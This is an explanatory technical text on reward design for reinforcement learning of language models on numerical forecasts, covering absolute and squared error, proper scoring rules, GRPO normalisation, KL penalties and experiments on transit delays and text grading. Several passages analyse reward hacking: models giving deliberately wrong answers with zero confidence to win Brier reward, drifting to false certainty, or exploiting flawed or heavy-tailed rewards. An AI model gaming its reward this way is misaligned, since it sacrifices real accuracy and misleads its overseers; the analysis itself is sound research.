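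The graded tolerance reward that Fang and colleagues used for transit disruptions lies between these cases. Suppose a disruption will last 10 minutes with probability 0.4, 100 minutes with probability 0.3 and 200 minutes with probability 0.3. With a threshold of 30 minutes, the best answer is 10, which earns 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 200 minutes and $\alpha = 1$, every plausible error falls inside the threshold, so maximizing the reward minimizes the expected absolute error, and the best answer is the median, 100. The threshold determines both which forecast the model should learn and how many of its early answers earn any reward.

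### Probabilities of yes-or-no events

Some models have to state the probability that something will happen, such as a bus arriving late. The recorded outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both outcomes lie at an end of the scale from 0 to 1, where the two normalisations agree, so the reward is 1 minus the absolute error. If the true chance is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected reward is

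$$qp + (1 - q)(1 - p) = 1 - q + p\,(2q - 1)$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $p$, so the best answer is always at one end. It is 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if $q$ is below. With a true chance of 0.7, an answer of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while an answer of 1 earns 0.70. The reward therefore trains the model to be overconfident. This is another case of the median result, because the median of a quantity that equals 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is 1.

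With 1 minus the squared error, the expected reward is

$$1 - q(1 - q) - (p - q)^2$$

which is highest at $p = q$. Stating 0.7 now earns 0.79 and stating 1 earns 0.70. Squared error on probabilities is the Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting. It is an example of a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery contrast it with the linear score, which gives a forecast the probability it placed on what actually happened. One minus the absolute error is exactly that score for a yes-or-no event. They find the linear score intuitively appealing but improper.

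Absolute error doesn't cause this problem when the target is the probability itself. Wise and Henrion graded expert systems against known probabilities, where an exact match is the best answer under either metric. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this. It trains a model to state its confidence in its answers, using the share of correct answers in the group of rollouts as the target. In a large group this share is close to the true probability of success, so the absolute distance works reasonably well. But right and wrong rollouts in a group have the same target, so the model can't learn from this reward to tell them apart.

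*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a mix of the group's accuracy and the rollout's own outcome as the target, and again takes the negative absolute distance as the reward. With an equal mix and a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the target is 0.85 for correct rollouts and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell correct rollouts from wrong ones does best by stating the median target, 0.85, so some overconfidence remains. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) accordingly class this reward as improper in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

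When the event is the model's own success, a proper score alone isn't enough, because the model can influence the event. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add 1 for a correct answer to the negative squared error. With honest confidence, an answer that has chance $q$ of being right then has an expected reward of

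$$q - q(1 - q) = q^2$$

which rises with $q$, so the model gains by choosing its likeliest answer. The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward becomes $q(2q - 1)$, which is negative when $q$ is below one half. On such questions a deliberately wrong answer with no confidence, worth 0, is better than an honest attempt.

An exact-match reward favours putting all probability on one option. Another remedy applies when the model's probability for each option is available directly. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to the sampled option. Averaged over samples, the update follows the gradient of half the Brier score, so the optimum is the true distribution over options.

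### Why spread among rollouts earns nothing

A model can also express uncertainty by giving different answers in different rollouts. If 60 per cent of its rollouts said 0 and 40 per cent said 5 in the earlier example, their spread would match the true probabilities. A pointwise reward, which scores each rollout by itself, doesn't encourage this. The expected reward of a mixture is the average of what its answers earn separately, so it is lower than the expected reward of the best single answer unless all the answers in the mixture tie for best. With range normalisation, the matched mixture earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76, less than the 0.80 from always answering 0. With per-item normalisation, it earns 0.64, less than the 0.70 from always answering 5.

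The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the reward, so it also covers tolerance rewards and squared error. For squared error, Park and colleagues show that the expected loss of a varying answer equals the variance of the truth plus the answer's average squared distance from the truth's mean, so any variation around that mean adds to the loss. In line with this, *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entropy of a model's predictions, a measure of their spread, fell by more than half during training on negative squared error.

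Losing the spread also removes a practical option. A user can sample many answers and report their median if absolute error matters or their mean if squared error does, but this choice makes no difference once nearly all the samples agree.

To give spread a value, a reward has to look at several rollouts together. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes the average absolute error of the predictions and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of them:

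$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model's predictions, and lower scores are better. In the example, always answering 0 has an expected CRPS of 2.0. The matched mixture has a larger average error, 2.4, but subtracting half its spread, 1.2, lowers its score to 1.2. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the CRPS is a proper scoring rule for whole distributions.

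Park and colleagues turn it into a reward for each rollout by measuring how much the group's score worsens when that rollout is removed. In their example, the truth is 5 and the rollouts are 3, 4 and 8. Absolute error ranks the 8 last. Their reward gives the 8 and the 4 0.36 each, but gives the 3 only 0.11 because it adds little to a group that already has the 4 just below the truth.

### What the proofs assume

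All of these results assume that training finds the answer with the highest expected reward. A real model is reinforced only for answers it samples, and the differences in expected reward can be small, such as 0.80 against 0.76. Tan and colleagues tested the incentive to answer wrongly on a model with 3 billion parameters. With the Brier score alone as the reward, accuracy fell below 0.1 per cent on all four datasets, as the theory predicts. With a bonus for correct answers and a double-weighted Brier score, accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another. On a reading task with some of the evidence removed, it fell from 21 to 10 per cent on the hard questions and from 63 to 53 per cent on the easy ones. The proof was right about which questions were at risk there, but it couldn't have been used to predict how much accuracy would fall on each dataset.

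The probabilities in the proofs describe what remains uncertain given the prompt. Damani and colleagues note that an answer to a question with a fixed solution is either right or wrong, and the uncertainty comes from the model's limited information or computation. If a model can work out or memorise the true value, its uncertainty disappears and the median, mean and likeliest value coincide. The CRPS then also favours a single point. The choice of denominator therefore matters most on items that stay hard to predict after training.

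The proofs also assume that the recorded values are correct. With faulty labels, the best answer is the median or mean of the labels, which may differ from that of the true values. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7 and one in ten outcomes, chosen at random, is recorded as its opposite. The event then appears in 66 per cent of the records, and a model trained on squared error does best by stating 0.66. Under absolute error the best answer is still 1, which is less sensitive to the mistakes but overconfident even with correct labels. Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by reporting the probabilities found in the labels, so any systematic error in the labels passes into its answers.

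## What scale and bounds do inside the training algorithm

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes transit disruptions will last, and its developers divide every error by 100 minutes before turning it into a reward. This makes every difference between rewards 100 times smaller, which can greatly change the result of training or have no effect, depending on the training algorithm.

In a plain policy gradient, dividing all errors by 100 makes each update 100 times smaller, just as dividing the learning rate (the setting for the step size) by 100 would. But common optimizers such as Adam divide each component of the update by a running measure of its recent size, so a factor shared by all rewards largely cancels.

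A factor that differs between prompts doesn't cancel in this way. Under per-item normalisation, a one-point difference between two rollouts still has twice as much influence on the model when the true rating is 3 as when it is 5.

### Scale and the KL penalty

A KL penalty makes the scale matter more, because the algorithm weighs the reward directly against the cost of moving away from the original model. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen copy from before training and $\beta$ for the penalty's coefficient. Training then maximizes

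$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

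Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains essentially the same derivation. According to Dymetman, researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language modelling found the result largely independently.

The formula implies that training multiplies the odds between two answers by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards. *DeepSeekMath* sets $\beta$ to 0.04, a value Fetanat still used in 2026. If one answer is 10 minutes closer to the truth than another and the errors are unscaled, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(250), a 109-digit number, and the penalty has almost no practical effect. Dividing the errors by 100 minutes reduces the reward difference to 0.1 and the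 multiplier to exp(2.5), or about 12. Two answers that were equally likely before training would then end up at 92 and 8 per cent.

Keeping the original errors and raising the coefficient to 4 would give the same policy. A coefficient copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the two projects' rewards have a similar scale.

Bounds limit how far the odds can move. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.04, the odds can change by a factor of at most exp(25), about 72 billion. Per-item normalisation makes the penalty for a one-point miss stronger in the middle of the scale. The odds of the exact answer against a one-point miss grow by a factor of about 500 when the true rating is 5, and by about 270,000 when it is 3.

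The penalty also preserves some spread among rollouts, but this spread need not match the model's real uncertainty. In the earlier example on a scale from 0 to 10, the true value was 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The answer with the higher expected reward was 0 under range normalisation and 5 under per-item normalisation, by a margin of 0.1 in both cases. If both answers start out equally likely, the better one ends up with a probability of 92 per cent under either normalisation, far from the true 60 per cent for 0 or 40 per cent for 5.

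### Why GRPO cancels the scale

Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which removes the scale altogether. Suppose every reward $r_i$ in a group becomes $r_i' = c\,r_i + d$, where $c$ is positive. The group's mean becomes $c \cdot \text{mean}(r) + d$, so each reward's distance from the mean is multiplied by $c$. The standard deviation is computed from these distances, so it is also multiplied by $c$. The new advantage is

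$$A_i' = \frac{c\,(r_i - \text{mean}(r))}{c\,\text{std}(r)} = A_i$$

which completes the proof. The reward $1 - |p-y|/w$ has this form, with $c = 1/w$ applied to the negated error and $d = 1$.

For example, errors of 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.54.

| Error | Error ÷ 100 | Advantage from either |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
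| 10 | 0.10 | −1.70 |

The factor $c$ only needs to be the same within a group, so GRPO also cancels per-item denominators. If an implementation instead divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts, a factor shared by the whole batch still cancels, but per-item denominators do not.

The proof doesn't cover tolerance rewards, exponential decay or caps on the error, because they do more than scale and shift the reward. The tiny constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation can also break the invariance. With a constant of 0.0001, dividing the errors in the table by 100 shrinks the advantages by only 0.3 per cent, but dividing the errors by a million makes the advantages about 29 times smaller.

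With only two rollouts in a group, even the relative size of the errors has no effect on the advantages. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better rollout always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Errors of 1 and 2 therefore produce the same advantages as errors of 1 and 1,000.

The division also changes what the KL penalty does. Vojnovic and Yun show that the exponential formula no longer describes the policy on which GRPO settles, partly because GRPO's estimate of the penalty has the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. Under their analysis for large groups, with two possible answers that start out equally likely, a KL coefficient of 0.04 leaves the better answer with about 99.96 per cent of the probability, whether the answers are ten minutes or ten seconds apart. Subtracting only the mean and using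 the KL penalty in its usual direction restores the exponential formula, so the scale of the reward matters again.

### Leaving out the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. They also stopped dividing each rollout's loss by its length, which had weakened the penalty per token on long wrong answers. Under Dr. GRPO, the errors of 1, 2, 3 and 10 give advantages of 3, 2, 1 and −6, and dividing the errors by 100 divides these advantages by 100.

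Subtracting a baseline doesn't alter the average direction of the update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so pushing every answer by the same amount has no net effect. A group's mean does include the rollout under evaluation, but Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this matters little:

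$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards})$$

The learning rate can absorb the constant $(G-1)/G$, but not the division by the standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own weight. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, since prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model gain weight because their rewards vary little.

The standard GRPO formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which narrows the gap in influence between easy and contested prompts but doesn't reverse it. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that a GRPO update equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between the right and wrong rollouts. The multiplier is 0.33 when seven of eight rollouts are right and 0.5 when they are evenly split. Without the division, the multiplier is the variance, or 0.11 and 0.25. Verma describes the standard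 formula as placing most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of individual rollouts but not of whole groups. The one wrong rollout in a seven-to-one split has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong rollout in an even split.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to the recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. The division raised the easiest and hardest problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. They also calculated that 44 per cent of groups of eight answers would be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model would learn nothing from them. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) avoid many such groups by training a small network to predict which questions will produce a wide spread of rewards.

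Error-based rewards produce fewer exact ties, so this filter works less well for them. If a group's predictions miss by 1, 2, 3 and 10 seconds, the standard formula gives them the same advantages as misses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours. That may help when precision matters at every scale, but it also amplifies differences smaller than the noise in the recorded values. Mean-only normalisation subtracts only the group's average reward, so larger differences in error have more influence, as they do in MAE.

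The choice may matter little for some tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares the two on school mathematics problems with a model of about 1 billion parameters. Dr. GRPO was ahead in both runs, by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points, but its own two runs differed by about as much.

### How the division reverses the 0-or-5 example

But normalisation can determine which answer the model learns. In the 0-or-5 example, suppose half the rollouts in each group answer 0 and half answer 5. With per-item rewards, if the true value is 0, answering 0 earns 1 and answering 5 earns 0.5. If the true value is 5, answering 0 earns 0 and answering 5 earns 1.

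Under mean-only normalisation, answering 0 has an advantage of 0.25 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Weighted by the probabilities, the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.25 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.05$$

so training pushes the model towards 5. Standard-deviation normalisation divides the advantages by 0.25 when the true value is 0 and by 0.5 when it is 5. They become 1 and −1, and the average is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$$

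so training pushes the model towards 0.

| Reward and normalisation | Advantage of answering 0 if the truth is 0 | If the truth is 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per item, mean-only | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| By range, mean-only | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Either, divided by std | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The signs stay the same however the group splits between the two answers, as long as both appear. The weighted median derived earlier therefore applies to per-item rewards under mean-only normalisation, but not under standard GRPO, which removes the weights that produce it.

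When a group contains only two different answers, the division discards how much better one is than the other. Training then favours the answer that scores better more often. For absolute error, this leads to the median, which is at least as close to the truth as any given rival at least half the time. Squared error ranks any two answers in the same order, so it also leads to the median, even though the mean minimises expected squared error.

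In the mixed-review example, the true rating is 5 in 55 per cent of cases and 1 otherwise. Under squared error, an answer of 5 scores 4 points higher than an answer of 3 when the true rating is 5, but 12 points lower when it is 1. Mean-only normalisation preserves the size of these differences, so it pushes the model towards 3. Standard-deviation normalisation removes the size and leaves only how often each answer is better, so it pushes the model towards 5, the better answer in 55 per cent of cases.

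A proper scoring rule can stop favouring honest probabilities in the same way. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and half the rollouts state 0.7 while the other half state 1. With 1 minus the squared error as the reward, stating 1 earns 0.09 more than stating 0.7 if the event happens and 0.51 less if it doesn't. The average advantage of stating 1 is −0.045 when only the mean is subtracted, but 0.4 when the result is also divided by the standard deviation, so the division pushes the model towards false certainty.

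Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation for groups with more varied answers. The average GRPO advantage of an answer $p$ is roughly

$$\sum_y \frac{\Pr(y)}{\sigma_y}\,\big(r(p, y) - \mu_y\big)$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are the mean and spread of the group's rewards when the true value is $y$. Unlike the weights in per-item normalisation, these depend on the model's current answers. As predictions for a likely event gather above one half, their rewards vary more when the event fails to happen than when it does. The penalty for overconfidence then gets less weight, which pushes the predictions higher still. In their experiments, models trained with the division became highly overconfident, while models trained without it did not.

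### Where bounds still matter

GRPO's invariance holds only for a reward used alone. If a project adds two rewards together, dividing one by a constant changes their relative weight. For example, a project might score the errors of 1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes and add a bonus of 1 for a clear explanation, which only the rollout with an error of 3 earns.

| Error | Bonus | Advantage, raw errors | Advantage, errors ÷ 100 |
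|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.72 | −0.70 |

With raw errors, the bonus adds as much reward as cutting the error by one minute. After the division, it adds as much as cutting the error by 100 minutes, and training discourages the most accurate answer. Putting both rewards between 0 and 1 makes this trade-off easier to see. Fetanat cites Ichihara and colleagues (2026), who found that GRPO with several rewards can improve one objective at the expense of others and proposed normalising the rewards to balance them.

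Scale also matters when one model learns several tasks under mean-only normalisation. If one task has errors in the thousands and another in the hundredths, the first dominates the shared updates. Dividing each task's errors by that task's range removes this imbalance without changing the relative size of errors within a task. Standard GRPO already balances the tasks, but it also equalises the prompts within each task.

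Extreme values cause a different problem. If the errors are 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, standard GRPO gives advantages of 0.580, 0.577, 0.575 and −1.732. No advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73 in size, which limits the bad answer's effect on the update, but the bad answer still almost erases the differences among the three good ones. Mean-only normalisation preserves those differences, but it gives the bad answer an advantage of −748.5 and the good ones about 250 each. Dividing by a constant can't fix either problem, because all four errors shrink together. Capping the error at 10 would restore the advantages of 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70, but it would also treat all larger errors alike.

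### Reward clipping and PopArt

Researchers met these problems years earlier when training programs to play Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one method to learn seven games whose scores had very different scales. During training, the method replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games, but it removed the difference between large and small rewards.

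In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for instance, eating a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet 25, but both counted as 1 after clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that this makes a program maximize how often it scores instead of its total score. The paper's alternative, PopArt, normalizes the values that the network learns to predict, using their running mean and standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same.

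Across 57 games, the typical size of the gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. With PopArt, the *Ms. Pac-Man* program chased ghosts and scored higher. In *Time Pilot*, however, the PopArt program headed straight for a valuable mothership and scored fewer points than the clipped version, which shot at anything that moved. A distorted reward can work better than the true score, particularly when a program plans only a few seconds ahead. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games.

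The effect of scale was much larger when one program had to learn all 57 games at once. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) used separate statistics for each game. They reported median scores, where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human player's score.

| Training method | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
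| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Clipping did not fully balance rewards across games, because the total reward also depends on how often a game gives points and how well the program plays. Later systems often left rewards unclipped, and *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compressing large values with a smooth function had become the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that such functions shrink large errors but leave small ones almost unchanged.

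### Heavy tails

Researchers have also proposed bounds as protection against reward hacking. A KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to answers for which the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and shows that the penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach any average reward, however high, while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and producing answers that are no better on average.

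The policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the original model by giving slightly more probability to answers with extremely high rewards. Suppose that, in the original model, the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1 per cent adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to 0.001 per cent also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be close to 10 in both cases.

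In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a heavy upper tail in the reward makes the normalizing constant $Z$ infinite for every coefficient, so no best policy exists. Dymetman notes that $Z$ is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. A negated error has an upper limit of 0, even without rescaling. Enormous errors can still disrupt training, but they produce extremely low rewards, which the optimal policy avoids. An error-based reward therefore doesn't cause this problem on its own, though the problem could arise if it is combined with another reward that has no upper limit.

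The evidence that heavy tails cause trouble in practice is also limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to imitate human preferences, and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a large KL divergence of 13.35. Policies that gain reward without improving are also only one family of high-scoring policies, and training may not lead to them.

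Kwa and colleagues prove a more favourable result for light-tailed mistakes in the reward. If these mistakes are independent of the answers' true value, and that value has no upper bound, then the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case but can introduce other mistakes. For example, a stock-trading program with a capped reward has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. A bound also doesn't stop a model from exploiting an ordinary flaw in its reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.04, if a bad answer wrongly earns 1 and an honest one earns 0.6, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer relative to the honest one by exp(10), or about 22,000.

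## Experiments comparing error-based rewards with other rewards

Four recent studies trained models on rewards computed from numerical errors, for tasks ranging from transit delays to the grading of text. None of them tests separately the effect of dividing the error by its worst attainable value. Fang and colleagues come closest; they trained models on the negated absolute error. Their training methods divide by the spread of rewards in each group, which cancels any divisor that all rollouts in the group share. A reward of 1 minus the rescaled error would therefore have produced the same updates, except for unreadable or extremely long answers, which have their own rewards or penalties. Most of the other comparisons concern the reward's shape, such as how steeply it falls as the error grows and whether a near miss gets any reward.

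### Three rewards for predicting transit disruptions

Fang and colleagues trained models to read a New York service alert, such as a notice that a signal problem is delaying trains, and predict the disruption's total length in minutes. The alerts don't state that length, so the researchers had a language model read each sequence of alerts eight times and used a majority vote to identify which alert, if any, announced the end. They excluded disruptions without a clear ending, leaving 21,092 with somewhat noisy durations.

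The study used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the general-purpose and math versions of Qwen2.5, a Llama 3.1 model, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Some runs used GRPO, and others used DAPO, a GRPO variant that lets the probability of good answers rise further in one update and skips groups whose answers are all inside or all outside the tolerance.

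The main comparison of rewards used the general-purpose Qwen model, DAPO and a threshold of 30 minutes. Compared with the graded tolerance reward, the negated absolute error lowered accuracy within 5 minutes by 2.9 per cent and raised MAE by 2.3 per cent, while the all-or-nothing tolerance reward lowered accuracy by 10.6 per cent and raised MAE by 5.4 per cent. The table converts these relative changes into approximate absolute values.

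| Reward | Within 5 min | Within 10 min | Within 30 min | MAE (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded tolerance | 43% | 64% | 81% | 38.5 |
| Negated absolute error | 42% | 61% | 80% | 39.4 |
| All-or-nothing tolerance | 39% | 55% | 77% | 40.6 |

Fang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their results may indicate how much runs can differ. They list the switch from DAPO to GRPO twice, with all other settings the same. Accuracy within 5 minutes falls by 2.4 per cent in one listing and rises by 0.2 per cent in the other. The two figures for switching to the DeepSeek model are −4.9 and −0.9 per cent. They don't explain these discrepancies. If the figures come from separate runs, a loss of 2.9 per cent could be due to chance, though the similar loss with GRPO (3.1 per cent) makes that somewhat less likely. The all-or-nothing reward's loss is well beyond these discrepancies, and was even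 larger with GRPO (13.2 per cent).

Part of that loss arises because the all-or-nothing reward favours a different answer. Suppose a disruption will last 5 minutes with probability 0.3, 10 minutes with probability 0.3, 15 minutes with probability 0.2 and 50 minutes with probability 0.2. An answer of 25 is within 30 minutes of every possible duration, so it always earns 1, while an answer of 10 earns 0.8 on average. But 10 is within 5 minutes of the true duration 80 per cent of the time, while 25 never is. The best answer is 10 under both the graded reward and the absolute error. Real disruptions are distributed similarly, with many short ones and a long tail.

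This can't be the whole explanation. An all-or-nothing reward with a 30-minute threshold depends only on whether an answer is accurate to within 30 minutes, yet the model trained on it was 4.3 per cent worse on that measure than the model trained on the graded reward. It probably had less to learn from, because only the graded reward gives a higher score to closer answers within the threshold. In several of the all-or-nothing runs, the share of answers accurate to within 5 minutes fell near the end of training.

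### Why the unbounded reward did not collapse

Fang and colleagues compared a model trained on the negated error with models trained on two bounded rewards. It finished slightly behind the model trained on the graded reward and ahead of the one trained on the all-or-nothing reward. They write that they bound their rewards because durations have such a large range that using the negated error directly is numerically unstable and can make training collapse, but their comparison shows no sign of either problem.

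The group normalisation probably explains this. With eight rollouts, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size, whether the worst answer misses by an hour or by a year. The runs also capped the size of each gradient. These two limits already reduced the damage that the bounded reward was supposed to prevent. The warning may still hold for training that subtracts only the group's mean, which the study didn't try.

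A tolerance reward still helps with outliers in one way. It gives absurd answers a reward of 0, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't erase the differences between good answers. This may explain the small gap between the two rewards, if the gap is real.

The negated-error reward's loophole for unreadable answers doesn't seem to have done much harm either. In most settings, the share of readable answers rose steadily to 100 per cent. The paper reports this share by model and prompt but not by reward, so the model could have used the loophole for a while in a few runs.

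### Conventional regressors still had the lowest error

Fang and colleagues also fitted conventional statistical models to numerical summaries of the alerts. The best of these, a support vector regressor, had a much lower MAE than the trained language models, but its predictions were within 5 minutes of the truth less often.

| Method | Within 5 min | Within 30 min | MAE (min) | Mean squared error |
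|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, graded reward, 10-minute threshold | 47.1% | 79.1% | 39.9 | 19,443 |
| Qwen, graded reward, 30-minute threshold | 43.1% | 80.7% | 38.5 | 19,110 |
| Support vector regressor | 34.9% | 81.3% | 30.9 | 13,174 |
| Always the average duration | 3.1% | 37.6% | 50.6 | 17,631 |

The language models were trained with a tolerance reward, under which errors beyond a threshold make no further difference, while the regressor's penalty had no such threshold. With this reward, a language model gains nothing by allowing for a very long disruption and does best by aiming at the most common durations, which are short. The difference is clearest in squared error, because a few very long disruptions dominate it. By that measure, the language models did worse than always guessing the average duration, which is the best constant guess for squared error.

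The threshold had the expected effect within the language models too. Raising it from 10 to 30 minutes for the Llama model, with $\alpha = 2$, lowered accuracy within 5 minutes by 11.3 per cent and MAE by 2.9 per cent. With a 10-minute threshold, changing $\alpha$ from 2 to 0.5 lowered accuracy within 5 minutes by 7.4 per cent, which makes sense because a 5-minute error then receives a reward of 0.29 instead of 0.75. MAE also fell by 9.2 per cent, which is harder to explain because neither version rewards reducing a large error unless the new error is below 10 minutes.

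The choice of reward also doesn't explain the whole gap to the regressor. The Qwen model trained to minimise absolute error directly still had an MAE of about 39.4 minutes. Its 100 training steps covered only 6,400 prompts, which may have been too few. Standard-deviation normalisation may also have contributed, because it removes the extra weight that large differences in error have in MAE.

Adding a table of typical disruption durations for each kind of incident to the prompt changed the Qwen model's MAE more than any change of reward in the same comparison. The table lowered MAE by 11 per cent, to about 34.2 minutes, but also lowered accuracy within 5 minutes by 8.9 per cent.

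### Exact match against graded rewards for grading text

A five-point scale leaves much less room for extreme errors than a delay measured in minutes. Zhang and colleagues trained models to grade written answers from 1 to 5 according to a rubric. They measured success by the Pearson correlation between a model's scores and the reference scores, averaged over four benchmarks, one of which resembles the training data. On their scale, a correlation of 100 means that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line.

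Their main experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already learned to grade through supervised fine-tuning. Further training with an exact-match reward raised the average correlation from 63.2 to 64.1. A reward equal to the negative squared error of the model's score reached only 63.4. On this evidence, giving credit for near misses was no better than rewarding only exact matches.

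Zhang and colleagues point out that many rollouts from a well-trained grader already give the right score. Exact match and negative squared error each give all of these rollouts the same reward, so the model can't learn which of them reasoned best. The two rewards also lead to the same update when some rollouts in a group are right and the others miss by one point. Exact match gives them 1 and 0, while negative squared error gives them 0 and −1, and these become identical once the group's average is subtracted. The size of a miss affects the update only when a group contains a miss of two points or more, which a competent grader may rarely produce.

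Their own method, REAL, bases its reward on the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score. Suppose the correct score is 5, and after one chain of reasoning the model assigns 90 per cent to 5 and 10 per cent to 4, for an average of 4.9. After another chain it assigns 70 per cent to 5 and 30 per cent to 4, for an average of 4.7. The model would most likely answer 5 in both cases, but the squared errors of these averages are 0.01 and 0.09, so the update favours the first chain, which left the model more certain of the correct score. REAL also adds a bonus for the log-probability of the correct score.

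| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 63.2 |
| Squared error of the chosen score | 63.4 |
| Exact match | 64.1 |
| Squared error of the average score | 66.0 |
| Log-probability of the correct score | 66.3 |
| Both of these combined (REAL) | 67.9 |

The row for log-probability alone comes from JEPO, an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues reimplemented. This reward ignores how far apart two scores are, yet it did about as well as the squared error of the average score, so most of the improvement seems to come from using the model's probabilities. Accounting for distance may also help, since the combination did best, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether a difference of one or two points is reliable.

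Because REAL's reward depends on the model's own parameters, the exact gradient has a second part, which adjusts the predicted score directly. The paper's ablation suggests that this generalised gradient is less important than the paper implies by presenting it as a key ingredient. The correlation was 67.3 without the second part, 67.9 with it weighted at 0.01 (the reported result), and 66.7 with the full weight from the derivation. Reducing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to four had a larger effect, lowering the correlation to 63.7.

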